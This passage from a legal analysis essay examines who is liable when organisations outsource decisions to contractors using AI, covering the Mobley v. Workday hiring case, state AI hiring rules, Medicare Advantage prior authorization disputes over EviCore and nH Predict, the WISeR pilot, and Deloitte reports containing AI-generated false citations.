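SCHUFA's reasoning is also more useful to the people affected. Article 86 of the AI Act gives a person the right to ask a deployer to explain certain decisions that the deployer takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output. If the contractor is the only deployer but the council takes the decision, Article 86, read literally, gives no right to an explanation, because no deployer has taken a decision. An applicant who lost her benefits would then be in much the same position as the woman who asked SCHUFA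 about her score. A court could avoid that result by treating the council as a deployer too.

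## Mobley v. Workday and outsourced hiring

In hiring, unlike advertising, the firm that commissions the work already owes a duty to the people affected. Three federal statutes forbid American employers to discriminate against job applicants: Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (race and sex, among other grounds), the Americans with Disabilities Act, and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects people aged forty and over. Each statute's definition of an employer includes "any agent" of an employer. That phrase is central to *Mobley v. Workday*, the leading American case on AI in hiring.

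In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software, but not any of the employers that had rejected him. Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) summarises his allegations. Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression and a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. From 2017 he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools, and was rejected every time. Unum rejected him within an hour of his applying at 12:55 a.m. Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job whose requirements, he says, matched the contract work he was already doing there.

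Mobley alleges that the software recommends which applicants to accept or reject, that it relies on biased training data, and that such tools can infer a person's race from details like a college or a zip code. He also says that some employers required personality tests that put people with depression at a disadvantage. Workday denies discriminating. Its spokesperson told HR Dive that its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control of hiring. No court has decided who is right. In the 2024 order, the court considered only whether Mobley's allegations, if true, would support a claim.

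### The argument that Workday is the employers' agent

Mobley's first complaint failed in January 2024, partly because, as Law and the Workplace (2024) reported, it was unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools is allegedly discriminatory." In his second complaint, he argued that Workday was an employment agency, an agent of the employers, or an indirect employer. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these statutes, had filed a brief supporting the agent theory, according to Seyfarth. Judge Lin accepted that theory in July 2024. She rejected the employment-agency theory because such agencies find candidates for employers, and Mobley had found the vacancies himself. She did not need to decide whether Workday was an indirect employer.

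Judge Lin began with the statutes, which forbid an "employer" to discriminate and define an employer to include its agents, so an agent that discriminates breaks the law itself. Workday argued that the word "agent" only makes employers liable for what their agents do, citing an earlier appeal ruling that individual supervisors cannot be sued as agents. Judge Lin answered that the earlier court wanted to spare individuals with limited resources and saw no need for suits against supervisors, because a liable employer would quickly correct them. Neither reason applied to Workday, which is not an individual employee and, on Mobley's account, is not under its customers' tight control.

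She then asked which function the employers had delegated. Rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview are traditional employer functions, and Workday offered on its website to reduce hiring time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". It made no difference that software did the rejecting. In an older case, a benefits administrator had used mortality tables that gave men higher payments than women, and the appeal court held it liable as an agent without considering how it made its calculations. Judge Lin saw no reason why the administrator should have escaped liability if it had instead sold the employer a program that made the same calculations.

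This reasoning does not make every software company an agent. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and rejects everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not liable, because the employer made the whole decision. An email provider is not liable for delivering the rejections either. According to Mobley, Workday's tools are different because they help determine who is rejected instead of just applying the employer's criteria.

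That distinction will be hard to apply to software that employers can configure. An employer might require a forklift licence, give extra weight to recent experience, and leave the rest of the score to the vendor's model. The licence filter resembles the spreadsheet and the model's score does not, but both may contribute to the same rejection. Vendors therefore have good reason to describe their products as passive tools, as Workday now does.

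Judge Lin's last argument was that a ruling for Workday would leave a gap in liability. At the hearing she described a vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling them. Workday's lawyer accepted that the employers could be liable for intentional discrimination only if they knew about it. Unless the vendor were liable as an agent, nobody would be liable for that discrimination. Companies could then avoid responsibility for hiring decisions by saying they had handed them to someone else, or to AI.

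The example is narrow, partly because an unknowing employer could still face a claim for disparate impact, which concerns a practice that disadvantages a protected group regardless of intent. Mobley alleged no facts showing that Workday meant to discriminate, so Judge Lin dismissed his intentional-discrimination claims, but she allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue. Her ruling also comes from a trial court, and the appeals court above it has not decided whether an outside agent like Workday can be liable.

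### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025 Judge Lin let Mobley invite others to join his age claim. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged forty and over who applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations". Applicants meet that description if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or Workday rejected them automatically. Workday's Candidate Skills Match feature rates how well an application matches the job posting as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A low score could count as a denied recommendation, but Judge Lin left the parties to work out which scores do.

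At this stage, plaintiffs have to show little more than that their claims are plausible and raise a common question, here whether the AI disadvantages older applicants. The certification only allowed lawyers to notify people of the case, and the court did not find that any of them had suffered discrimination.

Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, repeats a figure of 1.1 billion rejected applications and suggests that the collective could include hundreds of millions of people. Workday gave that figure when arguing that the group was too large to notify. It includes all applications rejected using the platform, whether or not AI had scored them, and Judge Lin called it a rough estimate that ignored the limits in her definition of the collective. By November 2026, a little over 15,000 people had joined the collective.

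The case grew in other ways. In July 2025, Law360 reports, Judge Lin refused to exclude applicants screened by technology that Workday had newly acquired. In March 2026 she confirmed that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the age statute. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, calls Workday's arguments "sketchy" and guesses that the company is fighting everything, partly to delay the case but mostly to narrow the issues before it settles. Bussing is too harsh on the argument that applicants cannot bring these claims. Two federal appeal courts, covering states that include Illinois and Florida, have accepted it, so an older applicant in Chicago may have no such claim.

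In June 2026 Judge Lin also allowed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, even for applicants who live outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday had argued it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable too. Lin disagreed, relying on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision under which an agent is directly liable for its own part in the employer's regulated activities.

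The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the two filings Workday made in response on 10 November. The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that each customer decides whether to switch the features on, that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that used a challenged feature and nearly 500 that did not.

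That last point is a good reason not to treat a quick rejection as proof that AI was involved. It does not show that the AI is neutral, though. Most applicants for most jobs are rejected, so the question is whether older applicants are rejected more often when a feature is on. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. So far the case has established that a vendor can be sued as an agent, and nobody has paid damages.

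### Why the employers remain liable

Workday's liability does not replace that of its customers. Judge Lin wrote that an employer is still liable for discrimination when it hands hiring, or another of its traditional functions, to an outside firm. She cited a 1978 Supreme Court decision that an employer cannot avoid its responsibilities by delegating discriminatory programmes to corporate shells. The statutes forbid an employer to refuse to hire someone on a protected ground, and an employer that follows somebody else's recommendation to reject an applicant is still refusing to hire. The employer's duty resembles a non-delegable duty, although it comes from statute rather than common law.

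The agent theory therefore lets an applicant sue the vendor as well as the employer, and an indemnity between the two would not bind her, just as it would not bind the pedestrian. Mobley probably sued Workday for practical reasons, since one case against it can cover hundreds of employers, while a case against a single employer would cover only a few of his rejections.

Applicants can expect less from the EEOC today than is implied by an attorney quoted by Sellers, who says the agency has made "very clear" that employers will be liable for their vendors' mistakes. After a 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, the EEOC moved to close its pending charges of that kind. The statutes did not change, so applicants can still sue, but they will usually have to pay for the statistics and the lawyers themselves. Some states have strengthened their protections.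 Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that since October 2026 Connecticut has expressly barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

### When a recruitment firm picks the tool

Workday's customers at least knew they were buying Workday's software. Suppose instead that the retailer from the delivery case hires a recruitment firm to fill fifty warehouse jobs. The recruiter advertises the jobs, runs 2,000 applications through a ranking tool it chose, and sends the retailer a hundred names. A 56-year-old applicant is not among them. The retailer never asks how the recruiter made its list.

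The recruiter chose and operates the tool, but the retailer remains the employer. To win on disparate impact, the applicant has to identify a specific practice and prove that it caused a significant disadvantage to older people. She also has to connect the recruiter's screening to the retailer. She does not have to prove that the retailer chose the tool, knew about it or intended any harm. Unlike the pedestrian in the delivery case, who needed evidence that the retailer controlled how the work was done, she can argue that the retailer delegated its own function of rejecting applicants.

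The retailer's best reply is that it never rejected her, because it never saw her name. That argument should fail if the retailer agreed to hire only from the recruiter's list, because that agreement made the list part of its own selection process. Federal agencies took this view in 1978, when their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures provided that using an employment agency does not relieve an employer of its responsibilities. But the guidelines do not cover age, and a court that insisted on a traditional agency relationship might require more control by the retailer than Judge Lin's test does.

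The statistics could be a bigger obstacle. Two thousand applications may be enough to reveal a pattern, but a dentist who asks the same recruiter for one receptionist will never generate enough data. The applicant could look at the tool's record across all the recruiter's clients, as Mobley wants to do across Workday's customers. That would be good evidence against the recruiter or the vendor, but weaker evidence against the dentist, whose vacancy might have attracted only young applicants.

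Title VII also lets a plaintiff alleging race or sex discrimination challenge a hiring process as a whole if its parts cannot be separated for analysis. She might therefore win without discovering whether the ranking tool, the recruiter's staff or the advertisement caused the disparity. The age statute lacks this provision, so the 56-year-old has to be more specific, and the identity of the tool matters more to her.

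If she does prove a disparity, the retailer has to justify using the ranking tool. For a race claim, it must show that the practice was job-related and consistent with business necessity. For a claim under the age statute, it must show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. A retailer that knows nothing about the tool will struggle to prove either without the recruiter's help. The EU's deployer test may reward a client for not asking about AI, but disparate-impact law gives an employer a reason to ask before it signs the contract. The incentive is reversed for intentional discrimination, because an employer that knew nothing about the tool can hardly have intended the result.

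The recruiter could be liable too. If it finds candidates for employers, it is an employment agency and may not refuse to refer people on protected grounds. Workday argued in 2024 that Title VII and the disability statute do not allow disparate-impact claims against employment agencies, and Judge Lin did not have to decide the point, so an applicant would be wise to sue the recruiter as the retailer's agent as well. The vendor is one step further removed from the retailer, but the statutory definition of an employment agency "includes an agent of such a person", so the law may also cover a vendor that screens applicants for a recruiter.

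### How an applicant would identify the tool

Mobley could at least see that he was using Workday's platform, because he created accounts on Workday pages, took Workday-branded tests and used addresses such as hpe@myworkday.com. But neither he nor the people who wanted to join his lawsuit could tell which employers had switched on the AI features.

The court's solution, set out in its *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025), was to have each person list the employers she had applied to. An independent administrator compared those names with Workday's confidential list of employers that had used the AI features. Only people with a match could join, and the parties would then ask the employers what the software had recommended. Applicants had to type the names from memory because Judge Lin accepted, in a *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (2025), that revealing even Workday's general customer list might harm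 the company. She made Workday pay for the extra work of matching the names.

Evidence of how the tools perform has been harder to get. Maatman and colleagues explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that in May 2026 a magistrate judge let Workday withhold its bias-testing data. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it to give legal advice. The judge also found that the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled its customers' applicant data. Some of the third parties the plaintiffs subpoenaed said the plaintiffs should ask Workday instead, and the judge could only encourage everyone to cooperate.

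An applicant rejected by a recruiter would face the same problem with one more company involved. The advertisement might not name the employer, and the rejection, if she gets one, will probably come from the recruiter and mention no software. She normally has to file a charge with the EEOC within 180 or 300 days, depending on the state, before she can sue. She could ask the recruiter which tool it used, but no general federal rule requires it to answer. Realistically, she would have to sue on what she knows, survive a motion to dismiss, and then demand the recruiter's contract with the vendor, the settings and the scores. Such a case can easily fail before that point, as Mobley's first complaint did.

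### California, New York City and Colorado

State and local rules could make up for some of these weaknesses. The table shows how three of these rules would apply to the ranking tool the recruiter chose.

| Rule | Whom the duty falls on | What the retailer still answers for | What the applicant learns | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California employment regulations, in force since October 2025 | The retailer, the recruiter and perhaps the vendor | Discrimination in its hiring | Nothing before she complains or sues | The state's civil rights agency or the applicant |
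| New York City Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023 | The recruiter, as user of the tool | Audit and notice only if it also uses the tool | That a tool will be used, and the audit results | The city, which keeps the penalties |
| Colorado's revised AI law, from January 2027 | The recruiter, and perhaps the retailer | Notice and explanation if it is also a deployer | That a tool was used, and its role in a rejection | The state attorney general |

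California's regulations come closest to Judge Lin's reasoning. They define an agent as a person who acts for an employer, "directly or indirectly", in a function the employer traditionally performs, and they expressly include screening applicants with an automated system. The word "indirectly" should make it easier to treat a vendor that the recruiter hired as the employer's agent. Employers and other covered businesses must keep data from these systems for four years, so the scores should still exist when the applicant sues. Evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a claim or defence, so a retailer that never asked its recruiter about testing would have little evidence to defend itself with. The regulations do not require anyone to tell applicants about the tool, although separate state privacy rules will require some businesses to do so from January 2027.

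New York City's law does more to ensure people are told that a tool exists, but it is much closer to an operator-based rule. An employer or employment agency may not use an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. It must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. In the warehouse example, these duties fall on the recruiter, and the retailer can plausibly say that it received a list of names and used no tool.

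The law would also do little for a 56-year-old, because the audits cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability. The city's rules apply only if the tool's output replaces human judgment or outweighs every other criterion, so a recruiter may decide that its own tool does not count. Mills puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day. The state comptroller's December 2025 audit, which Mills mentions, found that the city had received only two complaints in about two years. City officials had checked 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

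The recruiter's legal status also matters under New York City's human rights law, which makes an employer liable for discrimination by an independent contractor that is not its agent only if the employer actually knew of the conduct and acquiesced in it. If the recruiter is such a contractor, the retailer benefits from not asking about its conduct, much as an advertiser may under New York's synthetic-performer law. The retailer loses that protection if the recruiter is its agent. Federal law applies in either case.

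Colorado's 2024 law went further than both. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and it required deployers to carry out impact assessments. The legislature postponed the law and then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new version drops both requirements and relies mainly on disclosure. Deployers must tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision such as hiring. After an adverse decision, they must explain the system's role and offer a way to correct inaccurate data and seek human review.

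That explanation could be more useful to the rejected applicant than New York's advance notice, because she would receive it when she has a reason to act on it. The recruiter would probably have to provide it, because it used the tool to decide whom to put forward. If the retailer also receives the scores and relies on them to choose among the hundred names, it may be a deployer too, but only for the people on the list, which does not include her. She cannot sue under the Colorado law itself, but she could use the explanation in an ordinary discrimination claim against the retailer. Without it, she would have to start that claim by guessing whether any software was involved.

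## Health insurers that outsource coverage decisions

Judge Lin had to infer from general language in the discrimination statutes that employers stay liable for hiring they outsource. Insurers that sell Medicare Advantage plans can less easily dispute their responsibility, because a federal regulation makes them responsible for whatever their contractors do. Their experience is a good test of how much such a rule achieves.

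Health insurers outsource prior authorization, in which they cover a treatment only if the doctor gets their approval first. Insurers cite studies that found 20% to 45% of some treatments to be wasteful or ineffective, and the process can also catch doctors who bill for unnecessary procedures. But as medicine grew more complicated, reviewing the requests became expensive. According to a 2024 investigation by ProPublica and the Capitol Forum, insurers responded by hiring specialist firms to review requests in fields such as oncology, cardiology and imaging. The largest, EviCore, works for more than 100 insurers that together cover about 100 million people.

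### The rule that the insurer keeps ultimate responsibility

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Members of a Medicare Advantage plan get their cover from a private insurer under contract with the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. Federal regulations (42 CFR § 422.504(i)) require that contract to include a term under which the insurer "maintains ultimate responsibility" for complying with the contract, whatever arrangements it makes with contractors, their subcontractors or its own sister companies.

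The contract also requires the insurer to follow Medicare's rules on coverage decisions. If a subcontractor's software leads to improper refusals, the insurer has broken its contract with CMS, even if it did not know the software existed. A chain of subcontracts therefore does not protect a Medicare Advantage insurer in the way it can protect an advertiser under the AI Act.

The regulation also removes most of the benefit an insurer could get from not questioning its contractor. Every delegation contract must list the delegated tasks, require the insurer to monitor the contractor's work continually, and include a remedy for poor performance. Federal officials can inspect the contractor's "computer or other electronic systems" directly, and they keep that right for ten years. If something goes wrong, CMS considers the insurer's lack of oversight when it decides how severely to respond. It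 can send a notice or a warning letter, demand a corrective action plan, or impose heavier sanctions such as suspending enrolment.

This is close to a non-delegable duty, except that the insurer owes it to CMS rather than to the patient. A patient can appeal a refusal or complain to CMS, but the regulation does not entitle her to damages.

California has a similar rule specifically for AI. The California Legislature's *California SB 1120* (2024), in force since January 2025, bars software from refusing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must decide each patient's case individually, which is why people call the law the "Physicians Make Decisions Act", as the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024) notes.

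The California statute covers outside reviewers as well as health plans. Its general requirements apply to a plan "and any entity with which it contracts" to review whether care is necessary, so the contractor has duties too. The AI provisions also apply to a plan that works through another company that uses AI, and the plan must ensure that the tool meets the statutory conditions, including that it not rely only on data about groups of patients. An insurer is therefore responsible for the choice of tool even if its contractor made it. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes administrative penalties against the plan or insurer, and a wilful violation by a health plan is a crime. Unlike the fine for the unlabelled advertisement, these penalties fall on the larger firm.

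SB 1120 probably does not protect members of Medicare Advantage plans, however, because the Medicare Act overrides most state law on those plans.

### EviCore's adjustable threshold

When a doctor's office submits a request, EviCore's algorithm estimates how likely it is to be approved. If the estimate is high enough, the software approves the request at once. Otherwise, nurses and doctors compare the request with EviCore's medical guidelines, and only a doctor can issue a final refusal.

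Five former employees told ProPublica that EviCore could change how many requests went to the reviewers. Some insiders called the algorithm "the dial". Suppose the algorithm gives each of 1,000 requests an 80% chance of approval. If the threshold for automatic approval is 75%, the software approves them all. If EviCore raises it to 95%, all 1,000 go to reviewers, who will refuse about 200 of them if the scores are accurate. Refusals would then rise without EviCore changing its guidelines or its doctors, or asking anyone to be stricter.

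Those 200 refusals could all be correct under the guidelines, and the lower threshold might have let through 200 pointless scans. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told the reporters that raising or lowering the number of manual reviews did not appear to violate any standard. The number of manual reviews matters more if the reviews are poor. Gail Miller, a doctor who left EviCore after nine months, said her supervisor required her to decide at least 15 cases an hour, often outside her specialty. Medical societies have also complained for years that the guidelines are out of date or too rigid.

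A law like SB 1120 does little about the threshold, because EviCore already leaves every refusal to a doctor. The law also bars software from delaying care, so a patient could argue that sending her request to a slower human queue is illegal. A court may be reluctant to agree, since the same law requires human review.

EviCore's reasons to move the threshold vary by contract. Some insurers pay it a flat rate for reviews. Others have a "risk contract", under which EviCore takes over responsibility for paying the claims. If an insurer spends $10 million a year on MRI scans and EviCore brings the cost below that, it keeps the difference or shares it with the insurer. EviCore also promises insurers that they will save $3 for every $1 they pay it.

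An insurer on such terms does not have to mention the algorithm. A former sales executive said that insurers never explicitly demanded more denials and instead asked about "controlling the spend". But another former employee said that Aetna and Cigna (EviCore's owner since 2018) had requested "high touch" plans, which send more cases to reviewers. Aetna replied that it never automates medical-necessity denials but did not directly address those plans, and Cigna did not answer questions about them. Insurers could also ask EviCore to be less strict if doctors or employers complained about refusals.

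Under the European Commission's test for commissioned work, an insurer that requests a "high touch" plan has arguably made a decision about how its contractor uses AI. An insurer that signs a risk contract and gives no further instructions probably has not, although its patients may receive the same refusals. The Medicare Advantage rule makes both insurers responsible, so CMS does not have to decide which of them controlled the algorithm.

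Several former employees said that when EviCore needed to show enough savings to justify its contracts, it adjusted the algorithm without telling clients, so insurers may sometimes not have known about the changes. An insurer's own review department may also face pressure to cut costs, but it doesn't have to persuade its employer to renew a contract every few years.

Cigna replied on EviCore's behalf that EviCore uses algorithms "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care" and reduce paperwork. EviCore said it bases decisions solely on its guidelines and interprets them the same way for every client. According to Cigna, the teams that develop the algorithm and negotiate with clients work separately from the reviewers. That separation may protect a reviewer from commercial pressure in an individual case, but it does not address the former employees' main claim, because the threshold determines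 which cases reach a reviewer.

The public figures cannot settle the dispute. In Arkansas, which requires companies to publish denial rates, EviCore has refused almost 20% of requests in full or in part since 2021. Medicare Advantage plans refused about 7% in 2022. But EviCore reviews some of the most specialised and expensive procedures, and a careful reviewer might also refuse more of those requests.

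### The lawsuit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict

naviHealth manages the care that patients need after leaving hospital, such as a stay in a nursing facility. Its nH Predict software estimates how much care a patient will need by comparing her with similar past patients. UnitedHealthcare began using it in 2019. UnitedHealthcare's parent, UnitedHealth Group, bought naviHealth in May 2020 for more than $1 billion, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge: lawsuit over UnitedHealth use of AI can continue*. The purchase turned naviHealth from an outside contractor into a sister company, which has operated as Home & Community Care since 2024. Section 422.504(i) covers both outside contractors and sister companies, so the purchase did not change UnitedHealthcare's responsibility to CMS.

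Gene Lokken broke his leg and ankle in 2022, and UnitedHealthcare later stopped covering his care. His estate and other patients or their families are suing the insurer, its parent and naviHealth in Minnesota. They allege that the insurer used nH Predict in place of doctors and threatened to dismiss employees who departed from its estimates. They also say that patients win more than 90% of appeals against denied claims. That figure, if right, covers only the denials that people appealed, which may have been the least justified. UnitedHealth denies the allegations. Its lawyers wrote in UnitedHealth Group's *Letter from Defendants* (2025) that physician reviewers, not nH Predict, make the coverage decisions.

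In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim decided which claims could continue. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Medicare patients normally have to complete a four-level appeals process before they sue. None of the plaintiffs had done so, but Tunheim excused them. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that came close to the last level so that no case reached a court. If that was true, finishing the process was practically impossible. Some patients had also gone without care and become sicker or died.

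UnitedHealth argued that the patients should have sued the federal health secretary instead of the insurer. Tunheim rejected the argument, which would have let UnitedHealth use its position as a government contractor to shield itself from the suit.

He nevertheless dismissed five of the seven claims, including insurance bad faith and violations of state laws that require reasonable standards for handling claims. Federal standards already govern how Medicare Advantage insurers make coverage decisions, and the Medicare Act displaces state law on the same subject. The federal system that keeps the insurer responsible to CMS therefore removed most of the patients' own claims against it.

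The two surviving claims are for breach of contract and of the implied duty of good faith. They depend on UnitedHealthcare's plan documents, which told members that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" made coverage decisions and did not mention AI. Tunheim could compare that promise with what the company did without judging whether any refusal was medically reasonable. This basis for accountability is fragile, because an insurer could rewrite the sentence to say that staff use software supplied by others, and future patients might then have no contract claim.

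Humana also used naviHealth's software, but it does not own the company, so its case is closer to ordinary outsourcing. A federal court in Kentucky summarised very similar allegations about repeated denials and late payments in its *Memorandum Opinion Order* (2025) in Barrows v. Humana. Mealey's reports in *Judge: Humana Must Face Some Claims In AI Benefits Processing Case* (2025) that the judge let some claims continue because they concerned whether Humana's contract allowed AI. Whether the insurer owns the contractor seems to have made little difference at this stage.

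The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents on how nH Predict works and whether its makers meant it to replace doctors' judgment. The company must also disclose the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, how it evaluated and paid the care coordinators, and what its internal AI Review Board did. The company may withhold the source code, rules and data. The order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing is suspicious, but other changes in the company's policies could explain part of the increase.

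As of September 2026, the case was still in the evidence-gathering stage and the court had not certified a class. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies liability and includes a general defence that third parties caused any harm. But the insurer and naviHealth share lawyers, so they are unlikely to blame each other. Humana and naviHealth would have more reason to blame each other.

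### Medicare's own contractors in the WISeR pilot

In traditional Medicare, the government insures people directly and has rarely required prior authorization. On 1 January 2026 CMS began a six-year pilot called WISeR, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers services such as skin substitutes, nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy, which CMS considers prone to waste or fraud. As the principal, CMS hired six technology companies to review prior authorization requests. It invited them to use AI and lets them choose their own tools.

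A provider can skip prior authorization, but the company will then review the claim before Medicare pays it. Either way, the company earns a share of the money that Medicare does not spend. For a refused request, CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* starts from the average cost of the service in the region, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and speed. If the average cost were $5,000 and the company's final share were 10%, the company would earn $500 for refusing the request and nothing for approving it.

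CMS knows that this could encourage improper refusals and has added several safeguards:

- A licensed clinician must review every refusal.
- CMS audits the companies' decisions, and can cut their pay or remove them for inaccuracy.
- Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, at the company's expense, and can ask to discuss it with another clinician.
- A company receives only one payment per patient for each service, and loses it if the patient or provider wins on resubmission or appeal.

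These protections are stronger than if the company were simply paid a share of savings, but they depend heavily on doctors and patients persisting. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that nobody can appeal until the provider has performed the service and submitted a claim. Many patients will not risk having to pay for a procedure that Medicare has already declined to approve. If the doctor gives up after a mistaken first refusal, no appeal can overturn it, and the company keeps its fee unless an audit finds the mistake.

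The pilot reduced treatment in its first six months. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett in the medical journal JAMA, which found that epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% relative to other states, and the other targeted services by about 20%. Untargeted services did not change significantly. The figures include patients outside Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients may be larger.

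The study does not establish how many of the missing procedures patients needed. Levin-Scherz regards all the targeted services as low-value care but accepts that some patients might benefit from them. Some of the fall may also come from doctors who stopped requesting the procedures. In 2019, EviCore told Vermont's Medicaid programme that requests for heart scans had dropped by 38% in little more than a year. The company believed that doctors were making fewer inappropriate requests, while doctors said that legitimate requests had become too much trouble.

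More evidence that the pilot began badly comes from about 1,000 pages of records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS. Cohen (2026), writing for the group in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, says they show widespread delays and denials and contain reports of harm to patients. A later release contained letters that CMS sent to the companies between January and March. According to Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, CMS confronted four of the six companies over backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials. CMS noticed the problems within weeks, which counts in favour of its supervision. But it is both the principal and the supervisor, and the public learned of the letters only because of a lawsuit.

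### Who has paid, and what patients can find out

A 2018 audit is the best evidence that a regulator can influence a contractor through the insurer. CMS found that Health Care Service Corporation, a Blue Cross Blue Shield insurer, had relied on EviCore's outdated cancer guidelines, which contributed to "inappropriate denials" for 30 patients. EviCore retrained its staff, which should have helped later patients but did not compensate the original 30.

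Financial penalties have been small or have fallen on the contractors. Connecticut fined EviCore $16,000 in 2024 for more than 77 violations in 196 files, at most about $208 per violation. Carelon, EviCore's largest competitor, paid $13 million in 2022 to settle a lawsuit alleging, among other things, that it set its fax machines to accept only five to ten pages and then refused requests for lack of documents. Carelon admitted no fault. No regulator appears to have fined an insurer yet over EviCore's threshold or nH Predict.

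Patients insured through an employer can be worse off, because the Medicare Advantage rule does not cover them. Little John Cupp, a 61-year-old maintenance worker in Ohio, had such a plan with UnitedHealthcare. EviCore twice refused to approve a catheter examination of his heart, and he died of cardiac arrest in March 2022. Three of the four cardiology experts ProPublica consulted thought the examination was appropriate, while the fourth would have started with the cheaper stress test that EviCore approved. His daughter sued UnitedHealthcare and EviCore along with the hospital and his doctor, but her lawyer dropped the two companies from the suit. Under the federal law on employer plans, an insurer at fault owes only the cost of the treatment, which for this examination is generally about $3,500.

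Cupp's refusal letter disclosed EviCore's involvement in one sentence of 8-point type. Knowing that EviCore had reviewed his request would not have told him how the algorithm scored it or what threshold applied that week. The Minnesota plaintiffs needed more than two years and a court order to get documents about nH Predict. Most patients will never sue, and an insurer that knows this has less reason to fear being held responsible. CMS is much better placed to get this information, since it can inspect a contractor's systems without waiting for a complaint.

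CMS could also look at how insurers pay their reviewers. Section 422.504(i) holds an insurer responsible for the result of a risk contract but does not restrict the contract itself. The federal rules for Medicaid managed care, which serves people with low incomes, go further by forbidding payment terms that give the people or companies reviewing care an incentive to deny medically necessary services. A similar rule for Medicare Advantage would let CMS act on the payment terms without proving that anybody changed a threshold, but it would be hard to reconcile with WISeR, in which CMS itself pays companies for refusals.

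## Consultants who used AI in government reports

An insurer that hires EviCore knows that software will sort its patients' requests, but a government that hires a consultant to write a report may not learn how the consultant used AI until a reader notices that some of the sources do not exist. This happened in 2025 in Australia and in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, both times with reports by Deloitte, the largest of the Big Four accounting firms.

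### Deloitte's report on Australian welfare penalties

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises unemployed people who miss appointments or fail to look for work. Its IT system can suspend their welfare payments, and repeated breaches can lead to cancellation. In December 2024 the federal employment department hired Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to check whether the system worked as the law and the department's policy intended. Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025.

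On 22 August a journalist from the Australian Financial Review asked the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations about four of the report's references. A welfare academic, whom Fortune (2025) identifies as Chris Rudge, had noticed the errors. Emails released by the department show what was wrong with each reference. Two were books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. The third was a journal article that could not be found. The fourth was a real article under the wrong title, cited to support a point about modular software design, but it was about automation and conditions in social security. The report also contained an invented quotation from a judge in a case over "robodebt", an earlier scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients.

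Deloitte explained the errors in a letter of 2 September to the Department of Finance, which was considering whether Deloitte should have reported them under its contract. The consultants had used a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the system's code. The employment department had assessed and approved this tool, which ran on the department's cloud account and under its licence. At the end of the project, the team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house Deloitte tool, to shorten a summary of the robodebt case and to complete and format the citations. Deloitte staff reviewed this output and corrected some errors but missed others.

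The employment department therefore knew that Deloitte was using AI, but not that it was using it on the footnotes. Deloitte told Finance that it had informed the department of the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, replied on 8 September that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed citations but had never attributed the errors to AI. She asked the firm to correct the record.

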